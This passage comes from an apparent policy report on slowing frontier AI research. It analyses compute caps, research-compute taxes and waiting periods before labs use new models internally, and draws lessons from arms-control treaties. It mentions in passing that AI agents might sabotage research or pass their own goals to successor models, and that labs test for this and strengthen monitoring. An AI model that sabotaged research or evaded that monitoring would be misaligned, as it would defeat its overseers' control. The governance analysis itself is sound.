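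The group thinks that a good system of risk assessments would be better than a compute cap, because it would slow a lab only when slowing reduced the risk. Such a system would depend on experts' judgement of danger, which companies would lobby to influence and a hostile government could abuse. A cap would depend on whether a chip served a customer, which is easier to establish.

### Rapid catch-up after a cap ends

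Critics of limits often warn of an overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas that would let labs jump ahead as soon as a limit ended. If the jump were large enough, the limit would have replaced steady progress with a delay followed by a rush.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid catch-up progress only if two conditions hold. First, the limit must end suddenly or labs must find a way around it. Second, progress must be able to return to where it would have been without the limit. The second condition could hold fully, partly or not at all. It holds fully if an underlying trend continues during the limit and labs jump back up to it. It doesn't hold at all if labs resume at their old pace, in which case a two-year pause leaves them permanently two years behind.

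AI Impacts expects something in between and gives several reasons to doubt a full recovery. Labs learn from each large run how to do the next one, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10²⁷ the year before. A lab that has gone without better models has also missed the revenue, investors, skilled staff and faster research they bring.

A cap on training runs lets researchers keep finding improvements that they cannot yet use at full scale, while a cap on all research compute also slows their search for improvements. The formula gives a rough comparison for α = 0.6 and β = 0.8. After a long sixfold cut to training compute alone, a lab has software about 2.7 times as efficient as an unrestricted lab would have had at the same capability. If the cap were then lifted, the lab would progress about 2.7 times as fast as the unrestricted lab did at that capability,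 until the advantage faded. After a sixfold cut to all research compute, the factor is about 1.5.

The comparison leaves out new chips. Under a customer minimum, a lab could keep buying chips, use them to serve users, and move them to research as soon as the rule ended. If its fleet had quadrupled in the meantime, raising the research share from 10% back to 60% would give it 24 times the research compute it had when the cap began. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of surplus "dry tinder" and worries about it mostly under long international agreements, because it expects limits within one country to be shorter.

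Ending a cap in steps would prevent most of the rush if the government ends it by choice, but a court ruling or a change of government could remove it overnight. As felipecalerof points out, a growing overhang also makes a cap harder to keep in place, because reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper each year and the reward for breaking the rule grows. Over many years, weaker demand for research chips might slow hardware development and shrink the overhang, although the required customer service would sustain much of that demand.

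Whether a short limit is worthwhile depends on its timing. If a six-month pause ends well before models become dangerous, labs may pass through the dangerous stage as fast as they would have without it, or slightly faster. felipecalerof therefore argues that a slowdown should begin before that stage and last through it.

### A tax on research compute

A tax makes research compute more expensive without prohibiting any of it. felipecalerof would combine a hard cap on each company's research compute with a tax that starts just below the cap and rises with the amount used. Small developers would pay no tax.

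The argument for using both a cap and a tax depends on how the harm grows with research compute. If a little more compute could cause a catastrophe, a government needs to control the quantity, which a cap does. If the harm grows smoothly, as it might when society struggles to adapt to new technology, a tax lets labs continue the experiments they value most and drop the others. But those experiments may be the ones that most speed up self-improvement, and labs would drop them last.

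Suppose a lab has a research compute budget of $10 billion and the government imposes a 100% tax on everything above $4 billion. If the lab keeps to its budget, it can buy $7 billion of compute, because each dollar of compute above the threshold now costs two dollars. This 30% cut slows the lab by a factor of only about 1.3 with the illustrative values. If investors give the lab another $6 billion to pay the tax, it doesn't slow down.

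A lab in a close race might well pay the tax, and would be willing to pay more each year as AI research became more productive. felipecalerof sees this partly as an advantage, because it relieves some of the pressure that builds up behind a fixed cap. But the tax would restrain labs less as research got faster, unless the government kept raising the rate. It would at least raise money for safety work, and a company could plan around its cost more easily than around a cap that might be far too tight.

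Economists have objected to taxing all computing as a way to share out the gains from AI. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that such a tax would fall on workers through lower wages, because investors can put their money elsewhere. A tax on research compute alone would spare the chips that serve customers, and its purpose would be to discourage the taxed activity. It would still require telling research from service, and labs would have one more reason to blur the line, since doing so could lower their tax.

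Another option, which felipecalerof suggests, is to allow more research compute to a lab that convinces reviewers it can handle faster progress, so that safety work would earn the lab more chips. The reviewers would face the same pressure from companies as any other judges of risk, and companies would have more to gain from each decision.

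## Waiting periods and training delays

A waiting period bars a lab from using a new model to help develop later models for a fixed time after the new model's training ends. It restricts which models the lab can use for that work, whereas a cap on research compute restricts how many chips it can use. Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period on 30 November 2026, in an essay by Dario Amodei. In the essay, Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would make every frontier company wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

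### What happens during the wait

Suppose a lab with a 14-day waiting period finishes training a model on 1 March. Staff may begin safety work with the model that day, including testing it for dangerous abilities, looking for signs that it would sabotage research, and adjusting the systems that will monitor it. They cannot yet use it to write training code, suggest experiments or generate data for its successor. The lab's previous model keeps doing those jobs, with the same researchers and chips, until the new one can take over on 15 March.

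Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* why waiting periods cause fairly short delays. The lab continues its research with the best model already in use, so it loses only the small difference between that model and its newest one.

A waiting period limits how fast AI can improve itself. If each model has to wait 90 days before it can help build another, a chain in which every model helps build the next can produce at most about four models a year, however capable they become. With a 14-day wait, the maximum is 26. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

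Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, so a rule against it has to specify how much is allowed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, quotes a passage in which Amodei considers it unremarkable for models to write code that filters data, but dangerous for them to build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. A waiting period avoids the need to classify the activities in between, because every kind of AI-assisted research stays legal with an older model. For the same reason, a waiting period does not forbid full recursive self-improvement, although Amodei presents it as a way to prevent that. A lab could hand all its research to models whose waiting period had ended, and self-improvement would continue more slowly.

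### From 14 days to nine months

Anthropic's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it may get longer, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The law he proposes would let a government agency extend the initial 60- to 90-day period substantially.

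In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait as an alternative to its minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. Labs could use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research. The public would probably get each model before the lab's own researchers could work with it, which would reverse the usual order and give society more time to prepare. The wait would also delay when a lab's AI agents become capable enough to sabotage research or give the next model their own goals.

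*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes the shortest initial wait, 10 days, which might later rise to 90. During the wait, a lab could use the model internally only for safety testing, so the main purpose is to guarantee a minimum time for tests that a lab in a hurry could otherwise cut short. Some problems appear only when a model works on long tasks, keeps memories or cooperates with many other agents, so annawang thinks the wait should possibly lengthen as models improve.

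| Version | Length | Models it covers | Use it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Each model that advances the frontier | Research to improve the capabilities of future models |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Improving the capabilities of future frontier models |
| AI Futures Project | Nine months | All models | AI research, ideally with exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring |
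| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Model families substantially more capable than the last one to finish its wait | All internal use except safety testing |

Anthropic's experiment applies to its own use of AI and delays a step in its research, but it fails the third question in the opening section because the company can shorten or drop the delay at any time. A delay required by law could pass if someone outside the lab enforced it.

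### A worked example

Suppose a lab gets a new model every 182 days. Compared with people working alone, its research moves 1.5 times as fast with the old model and twice as fast with the new one. These speeds are illustrative but close to a recent estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI currently speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7.

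Without a wait, the lab does 182 × 2 = 364 days' worth of human-only research before the next model arrives. With a 14-day wait, it spends 14 days at the old speed and 168 at the new one, which comes to 357 days' worth, or about 2% less. With a 90-day wait, the total is 319, or about 12% less. In general, as long as the wait is shorter than the time between models:

share of research lost = (wait / time between models) × (1 − old speed / new speed)

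If the new model instead raises the speed from 2 to 4, the last factor grows from a quarter to a half, and the same 90-day wait reduces the lab's progress by about 25%. Faster research might also produce new models more often. If they came every 91 days, a 90-day wait would cover almost the whole interval and reduce progress by about 49%.

A nine-month wait is longer than the 182 days between models, so the lab would spend about half its time with a model two generations old. It would lose about 34% of its progress if each generation raises research speed by a third, as in the first case, and about 63% if each generation doubles it.

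A waiting period therefore slows research most when AI is speeding it up most, which is when a slowdown would be most useful, whereas a constant cap on compute causes most of its delay earlier. The AI Futures Project also sees a political advantage, since people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid should expect little loss from a wait. But a waiting period has little effect today, and it would have even less if Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for under half of Anthropic's acceleration, because the gap between the old and new speeds would be smaller.

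### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

The waiting period was one of several measures in Amodei's essay, and some news reports confused them with one another. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six-week delay as a delay to a model's release, but it applied to pretraining, which Anthropic moved from November to January for its next generation of models.

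Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows its developers' intentions and human values. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if unsatisfied with its progress by January. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime.

Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. That delay restricts the lab's own work more directly than the pause in general releases that Amodei announced in the same essay. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding a model back from the public unless the developer also delays development and internal use, because otherwise the lab keeps improving its models while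 everyone else has to use older ones.

In the preceding months, dozens of technical employees had also moved indefinitely from Anthropic's reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), pretraining and inference teams to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were in the process of moving, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

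The staff moves might slow research more than the pretraining delay does. Suppose the people who left had supplied a tenth of the lab's research labour (an invented figure). Research effort would then fall by about 6% under the growth law from the section on how AI speeds up research, with α at 0.45. If it stayed at that level for a year, the lab would lose about three weeks of work. Anthropic could reduce the loss by hiring replacements or giving the remaining researchers more AI agents.

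How much the pretraining pause delayed Anthropic depends on what the company would otherwise have done. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which reproduces the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause would not have slowed development. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would prompt a whistleblower to come forward. The dates Amodei gave suggest that Anthropic did change its plans, but outsiders have only the company's statements as evidence.

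Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

### How much later dangerous AI would arrive

A six-week delay can matter in a race between companies but make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Lifland estimated that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

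Lifland used two milestones for waiting periods. The first is an AI as good as the top human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock ran the same group's latest model for a third milestone, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
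|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that the lab keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's.

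A rough calculation shows why the delays come out at one to three times the length of the wait. Each time better AI makes research 1% faster, the lab has to work at the slightly slower speed for one more waiting period, so it loses about 1% of a waiting period. A doubling of speed takes about 70 steps of 1% and therefore costs about 0.7 of a waiting period. Adding up all the steps gives:

total delay ≈ wait × ln(final research speed / initial research speed)

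If research with AI's help goes from 1.5 to 12 times the human-only speed (three doublings), a 14-day wait delays the lab by about 29 days in total. The rule overstates the effect of long waits because they slow research, which gives the newest model a smaller lead over the one the lab is allowed to use. This fits Gould and Bostock's results, in which the 14-day wait causes a delay 2.6 times its length and the 60-day wait only 2.1 times.

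All of these delays are much shorter than Amodei hoped to gain from pacing. In September he argued that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not delay them that long. The delays are also short compared with the AI Futures Project's estimate for its preferred measure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two of the group's members, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and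 a waiting period has more lasting benefits.

### Why postponing one training run changes so little

Anthropic's next model may arrive up to six weeks late, but the models after it will hardly be late, because researchers and AI agents keep looking for improvements while the training run is on hold. They may also be able to use some of the chips Anthropic had set aside for pretraining. If software efficiency triples every year, as in the baseline example in Anthropic's safety policy, six weeks of research raises it by about 13.5%, so a run that starts in January gets more out of the same hardware than one that started in November.

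The lab does lose six weeks of research help from the next model. In the worked example, it works at 1.5 times the human-only speed instead of 2 times for 42 days, and falls behind by 21 days of human-only research. Once the new model arrives, the lab can do that much in about ten days. The better software and the spare chips reduce the loss further. By the time a lab builds a dangerous model, perhaps several runs later, its progress depends on all the research and hardware it has accumulated, so the date of one earlier run matters little.

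Because labs learn from each large run, postponing one can slow progress more than this calculation suggests. But Lifland expects a 14-day wait kept up throughout to cause more delay than the one-time six-week postponement, because the wait delays every new model.

The value of the delay also depends on how Anthropic uses the time. Spending the six weeks making the new model's weights much harder to steal could be worthwhile even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days.

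### What counts as a new model

Both Anthropic's experiment and Amodei's law would cover only models that are clearly better than earlier ones. A lab could try to stay below such a threshold by improving its model in small steps. Ten updates that each add 5% on some measure improve the model by 63% in total, though none looks significant alone. annawang would compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains would add up until they triggered a new wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

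It is also hard to say when training ends, because labs often keep refining a model long after pretraining. They save checkpoints, copies of the weights at different stages. If the waiting period started at the first checkpoint, it could end before the model was finished. Under a 14-day wait, a lab that updated its models weekly could never use any version if every update restarted the wait for the whole model family. The lab would also have a reason to delay safety fixes.

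annawang's solution is to give each checkpoint its own clock. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor and may use that checkpoint once the waiting period has passed. A lab that filed a checkpoint every day would always be working with one that was 14 days old, so frequent updates would neither shorten the wait nor extend it.

But a hash identifies only the weights. A lab could recover some of the lost speed, without starting a new waiting period, by improving the software that lets an older model work as an agent or by giving the model more computing power for each task.

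annawang would let the developer continue training during the wait. A ban on further training would encourage labs to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and ideas for better training would pile up until the ban ended.

### What counts as capabilities research

A waiting period that allows safety work with the new model gives the lab a reason to describe borderline projects as safety work. For Larsen and Dean, capabilities work includes experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and using AI to support any of these. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases.

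Safety tests can be edge cases for a waiting period. To find out whether a model could automate AI research, evaluators have to give it AI research tasks. Anthropic, for example, asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. If evaluators used the lab's real training code, the new model could produce a useful improvement on the first day of its waiting period. A rule could forbid the lab to use anything the model produced during tests, but the evaluators would still remember any good ideas they saw.

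A narrower exception is harder to abuse, but it also keeps the best model away from safety researchers. annawang accepts this drawback and allows only safety testing. The AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt safety research and monitoring too, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

A lab could also break the rule outright by running its new model on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) therefore argues that even a delay on internal deployment requires audited records of how a company uses its computing power.

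### Exceptions and rivals' models

Some emergencies would justify ending a wait early. If a model were already causing damage and the lab had just trained a corrected version that could counter it, a 90-day wait could make the damage worse. Anthropic can make such exceptions to its own experiment. Under annawang's proposal, the auditor could release one named checkpoint, only for use against a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. These conditions would make it difficult for a lab to treat ordinary commercial pressure as an emergency.

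elifland and romeo distinguish waits that apply only inside the lab from uniform waits that also apply to outside users. If only the developer has to wait, a lab that releases its model immediately gives rivals a research tool that it cannot yet use itself. This resembles Jeremy Howard's rule, and two labs could each do research with the other's newest model. A uniform wait would prevent this, but the lab would have to stop customers from using the model for AI research, with a filter much like the one Anthropic put on Fable 5.

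## Arms control agreements that limited the leading powers themselves

The Non-Proliferation Treaty set no limits on the nuclear powers' arsenals, but several other agreements restricted what the strongest states could build or test. Negotiators had to choose what to count or forbid, and governments usually moved money and talent to whatever the agreements didn't cover.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | Where effort went |
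|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Exchanged building plans, watched shipyards | Cruisers, and carriers up to their own limit |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own sensors | Underground tests |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | More warheads per missile |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | A secret Soviet programme |
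| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | Inspectors at bases and factories | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
| START I, 1991, and New START, 2010 | Long-range launchers and their warheads | Inspectors and data exchanges | Stored warheads, bomber weapons, new kinds of weapon |

### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading into a battleship race that none of them could easily afford. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a US Navy history, puts money first among the reasons for stopping. During a deep recession, American voters had turned against a plan to build more than 50 major warships, with which the US fleet would have surpassed Britain's. Japan's chief delegate also saw an advantage in limits, because if Japan accepted a cap, the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too (National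 WWII Museum, *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*).

The Washington Naval Treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty listed the capital ships each power could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to make most of their other capital ships unfit for war within six months and finish scrapping them within 18.

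The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took years to build in a yard that foreigners could often observe, and the powers agreed to tell one another when they laid down a new one and how large it would be. Tonnage was harder to judge from outside, and several of Japan's cruisers later exceeded their permitted size.

Cruisers were also the treaty's main gap. It limited warships other than capital ships and carriers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a navy could build. The leading navies responded by building cruisers up to those limits. A conference in 1927 failed to close the gap. Two years later, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Geneva Naval Conference, 1927*, Britain and the United States agreed on a limit of 50 cruisers and 339,000 tons. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines, eight years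 after the cap on battleships.

Carriers had a separate limit, but in 1922 it was mostly unused, and each power could convert two large hulls that the limits on battleships and battlecruisers would otherwise have forced it to scrap. The United States turned two battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan also converted two hulls. Somogyi and Blanton credit these clauses with a significant part in the later rise of the carrier, which replaced the battleship as the main weapon at sea.

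Even so, the treaty did limit the leading powers. They cancelled ships they were already building, which saved them a great deal of money. But Japan resented its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would not renew the limits. By the end of the decade, the other powers were also building without those limits.

### Nuclear tests moved underground

By the early 1960s, radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular worldwide. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain discussed a complete ban, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so verifying a ban would have required inspecting suspicious sites. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The three countries settled for banning the tests they could detect from outside one another's territory.

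The Partial Test Ban Treaty did not limit underground tests. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, says that all the nuclear-weapon states kept testing underground to develop new weapons. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its roughly 1,000 tests after the treaty. Although France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere for years, it worked well as a public health measure, but it did much less to slow weapons development.

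A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts the arguments over whether the Soviets were cheating, which helped delay ratification for 16 years. American and Soviet scientists helped end the dispute in 1988 by measuring explosions at each other's test sites.

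### SALT I and the multiple-warhead missile

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972. One of them, usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists 1,054 land-based silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, with caps of 710 and 950 on submarine launch tubes. Each side would monitor the other with satellites and similar means, without having to admit inspectors, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide things from it.

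A satellite photograph of a silo doesn't show how many warheads the missile inside carries. SALT I did not limit warheads, and both countries were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. The United States replaced 550 of its single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three. The new missiles carried 1,650 warheads and the other 504 missiles carried one each, so the same 1,054 silos now held 2,154 warheads. The NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, which counts stockpiled warheads, shows a similar rise for land-based missiles, from 1,096 in 1969 to 2,251 in 1975.

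The growth continued for another decade. According to figures from the Naval Submarine League, a US association, the number of American long-range missiles and bombers stayed between 1,875 and 2,200 through 1990, while the warheads they carried peaked at around 13,600 in 1987. The Soviet Union followed the same course. In December 1980 Britain's defence secretary told Parliament that the Soviet Union had about 8,500 warheads on the kinds of system covered by the talks, against about 9,000 for the United States (Hansard, 1980). *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) explains that the Soviet land-based missile force overtook the American one because its large missiles could carry so many warheads.

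The SALT I freeze required little of the United States, which had added no long-range missiles since 1967 and was investing instead in MIRVs, multiple warheads that a single missile can send to separate targets. The Soviet Union gave up an active programme, having deployed about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Henry Kissinger, who led the negotiations for the White House, said in 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". Arms Control Wonk (2016) doubts he was being candid, because the key participants had known that warhead numbers would rise sharply.

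The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, required the United States to give up more. It limited each side to 200 interceptors against incoming missiles, later 100, whereas the full American programme would have had 12 interceptor complexes. Each government had its own reason to stop, because it feared that a race to build defences would force it to build more offensive missiles as well. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

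### Inspectors and counting rules

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling because finding one missile is enough to prove a violation, whereas under a ceiling of 500 an inspector would have to find 501.

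Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice, and for 13 years kept a permanent post outside one missile plant in each country. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one, so American inspectors had to examine the large containers leaving the plant. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, which both countries kept. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. By then China, which had never joined, had built a large force of the kinds of missiles the treaty banned.

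START I, signed in 1991, limited warheads, which SALT I had not done. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on no more than 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Inspectors could not look inside every missile at once, so the treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, such as ten for the Soviet SS-18. Inspectors could then pick individual missiles and check that they carried no more than the assigned number.

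Some of START's counting rules were generous. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, and a warhead that went into storage no longer counted. Still, the cuts were large. In 1990 the United States had more than 12,000 warheads on 1,875 long-range missiles and bombers. By July 2009, under START's rules, it had 5,916 warheads on 1,188 missiles and bombers.

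*New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits this series of treaties with the dramatic reductions in nuclear arsenals since the Cold War. Both governments also wanted smaller and cheaper arsenals by then, but inspections let each side make cuts without having to trust the other.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans every party from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, with no privileged group like the five recognised nuclear powers. But the convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

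The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that sponsored the convention, and it expanded its weapons programme after signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

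Inspections would have made this harder, but they might not have found a stockpile to count, because the same fermenters can produce a vaccine or a weapon and a small sample can grow into a large stock within weeks. The convention still has no inspectors. The parties negotiated an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001 because it thought inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose companies' trade secrets.

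The United States had already given up biological weapons on its own in 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought such weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and that an American programme might encourage poorer states to start their own.

### What has replaced New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, capped the United States and Russia each at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, as NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026) reports. It counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of assigning a number by type, and allowed 18 on-site inspections a year.

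The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a US report that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Without inspections, the United States could no longer be sure whether it had. Russia had also been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which fell outside the treaty's definitions.

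New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding limit has replaced it. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification. President Trump first said that this sounded like a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better one. The White House press secretary, when asked, knew of no temporary arrangement to keep the limits, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August.

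On 19 November Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement contains no steps towards limits on arsenals. The statement also sets no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

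The American government wants China in any new treaty, but China has less reason to accept a cap because its arsenal is much smaller, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump said China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. But Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

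Limits are also harder to set among three rivals than between two. Two countries can accept equal limits, but if the United States wants enough warheads to deter Russia and China together, and each of them wants to match the United States, no set of limits satisfies all three.

### Four conditions and their exceptions

The agreements that worked best limited things that outsiders could count, bound rivals at the same time, included inspection where those things were easy to hide, and were made when each side had its own reasons to stop. None of these conditions is enough alone, and agreements have sometimes worked without one of them.

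SALT I limited missile launchers, which were easy to count, and the parties kept to the limit. It failed to restrain firepower because the number of launchers was no longer a good measure of firepower once one missile could carry ten warheads. A limit needs to apply to something that can be counted and whose capability is hard to increase.

Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons shows that a government will sometimes stop without asking its rival for anything in return, at least when it expects to lose little. Stopping alone is much harder when the activity still seems valuable. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

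Battleships and silos are too large to hide, so limits on them did not require inspections. More surprisingly, the long pause in nuclear testing has also lasted without them. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in 1996, but it has never taken effect because it still lacks nine of the ratifications it requires, including those of the United States, Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) explains that nobody can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

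The pause in nuclear testing has held partly because a worldwide network of sensors can detect most nuclear explosions. The nuclear powers could also continue developing weapons without testing, because they had results from more than 2,000 earlier tests and moved their work to supercomputer simulations and laboratory experiments that produce no self-sustaining chain reaction.

The lack of inspection matters for very small tests. The United States alleges that China set off a 10-ton explosion in June 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). That would be one fifteen-thousandth of the 150 kilotons that the 1974 treaty allowed. China denies it, and the seismic data are inconclusive. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that both the United States and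 Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. Either can do so at any time, much as Anthropic can drop its 14-day waiting period. Neither country has carried out an openly declared test in three decades, which suggests that a voluntary limit can last a long time if breaking it brings little benefit. A lab may have more to gain from breaking a waiting period that holds back its best research tool.

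A stronger party can hold an unwilling one to a limit for as long as it is prepared to enforce it. After the First World War, the victors imposed limits on Germany against its will in the Treaty of Versailles. These constrained German forces for a time, but Germany rearmed in the 1930s when the other powers would no longer stop it. In 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that accepted this rearmament.

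### Chips and algorithms

Inspectors could count large clusters of AI chips, as they could battleships, which makes chips easier to monitor than bacteria, but a count wouldn't show what the chips were doing. Algorithmic insights have no physical form to inspect, and researchers can take them to another company in their heads. A limit on research compute would therefore push labs to get more out of each chip, just as the limit on missile launchers favoured missiles with more warheads.

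Such a shift weakens a limit but does not necessarily defeat it, since better software made up for only part of the loss in the earlier estimates for a compute cap. The history of the aircraft carrier suggests a less predictable risk, which is that labs short of chips might put more effort into methods that need few of them. If one of those methods worked very well, counting chips would no longer show who was building the most capable models.

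## Laws, verification and competition: what would make an internal limit hold

A lab that slows down voluntarily can speed up again whenever it likes, and its rivals gain on it in the meantime. Every lab might prefer a general slowdown to a general race, yet racing could still be its best choice whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among American AI developers that progress may soon need to slow but that no lab can realistically slow down alone.

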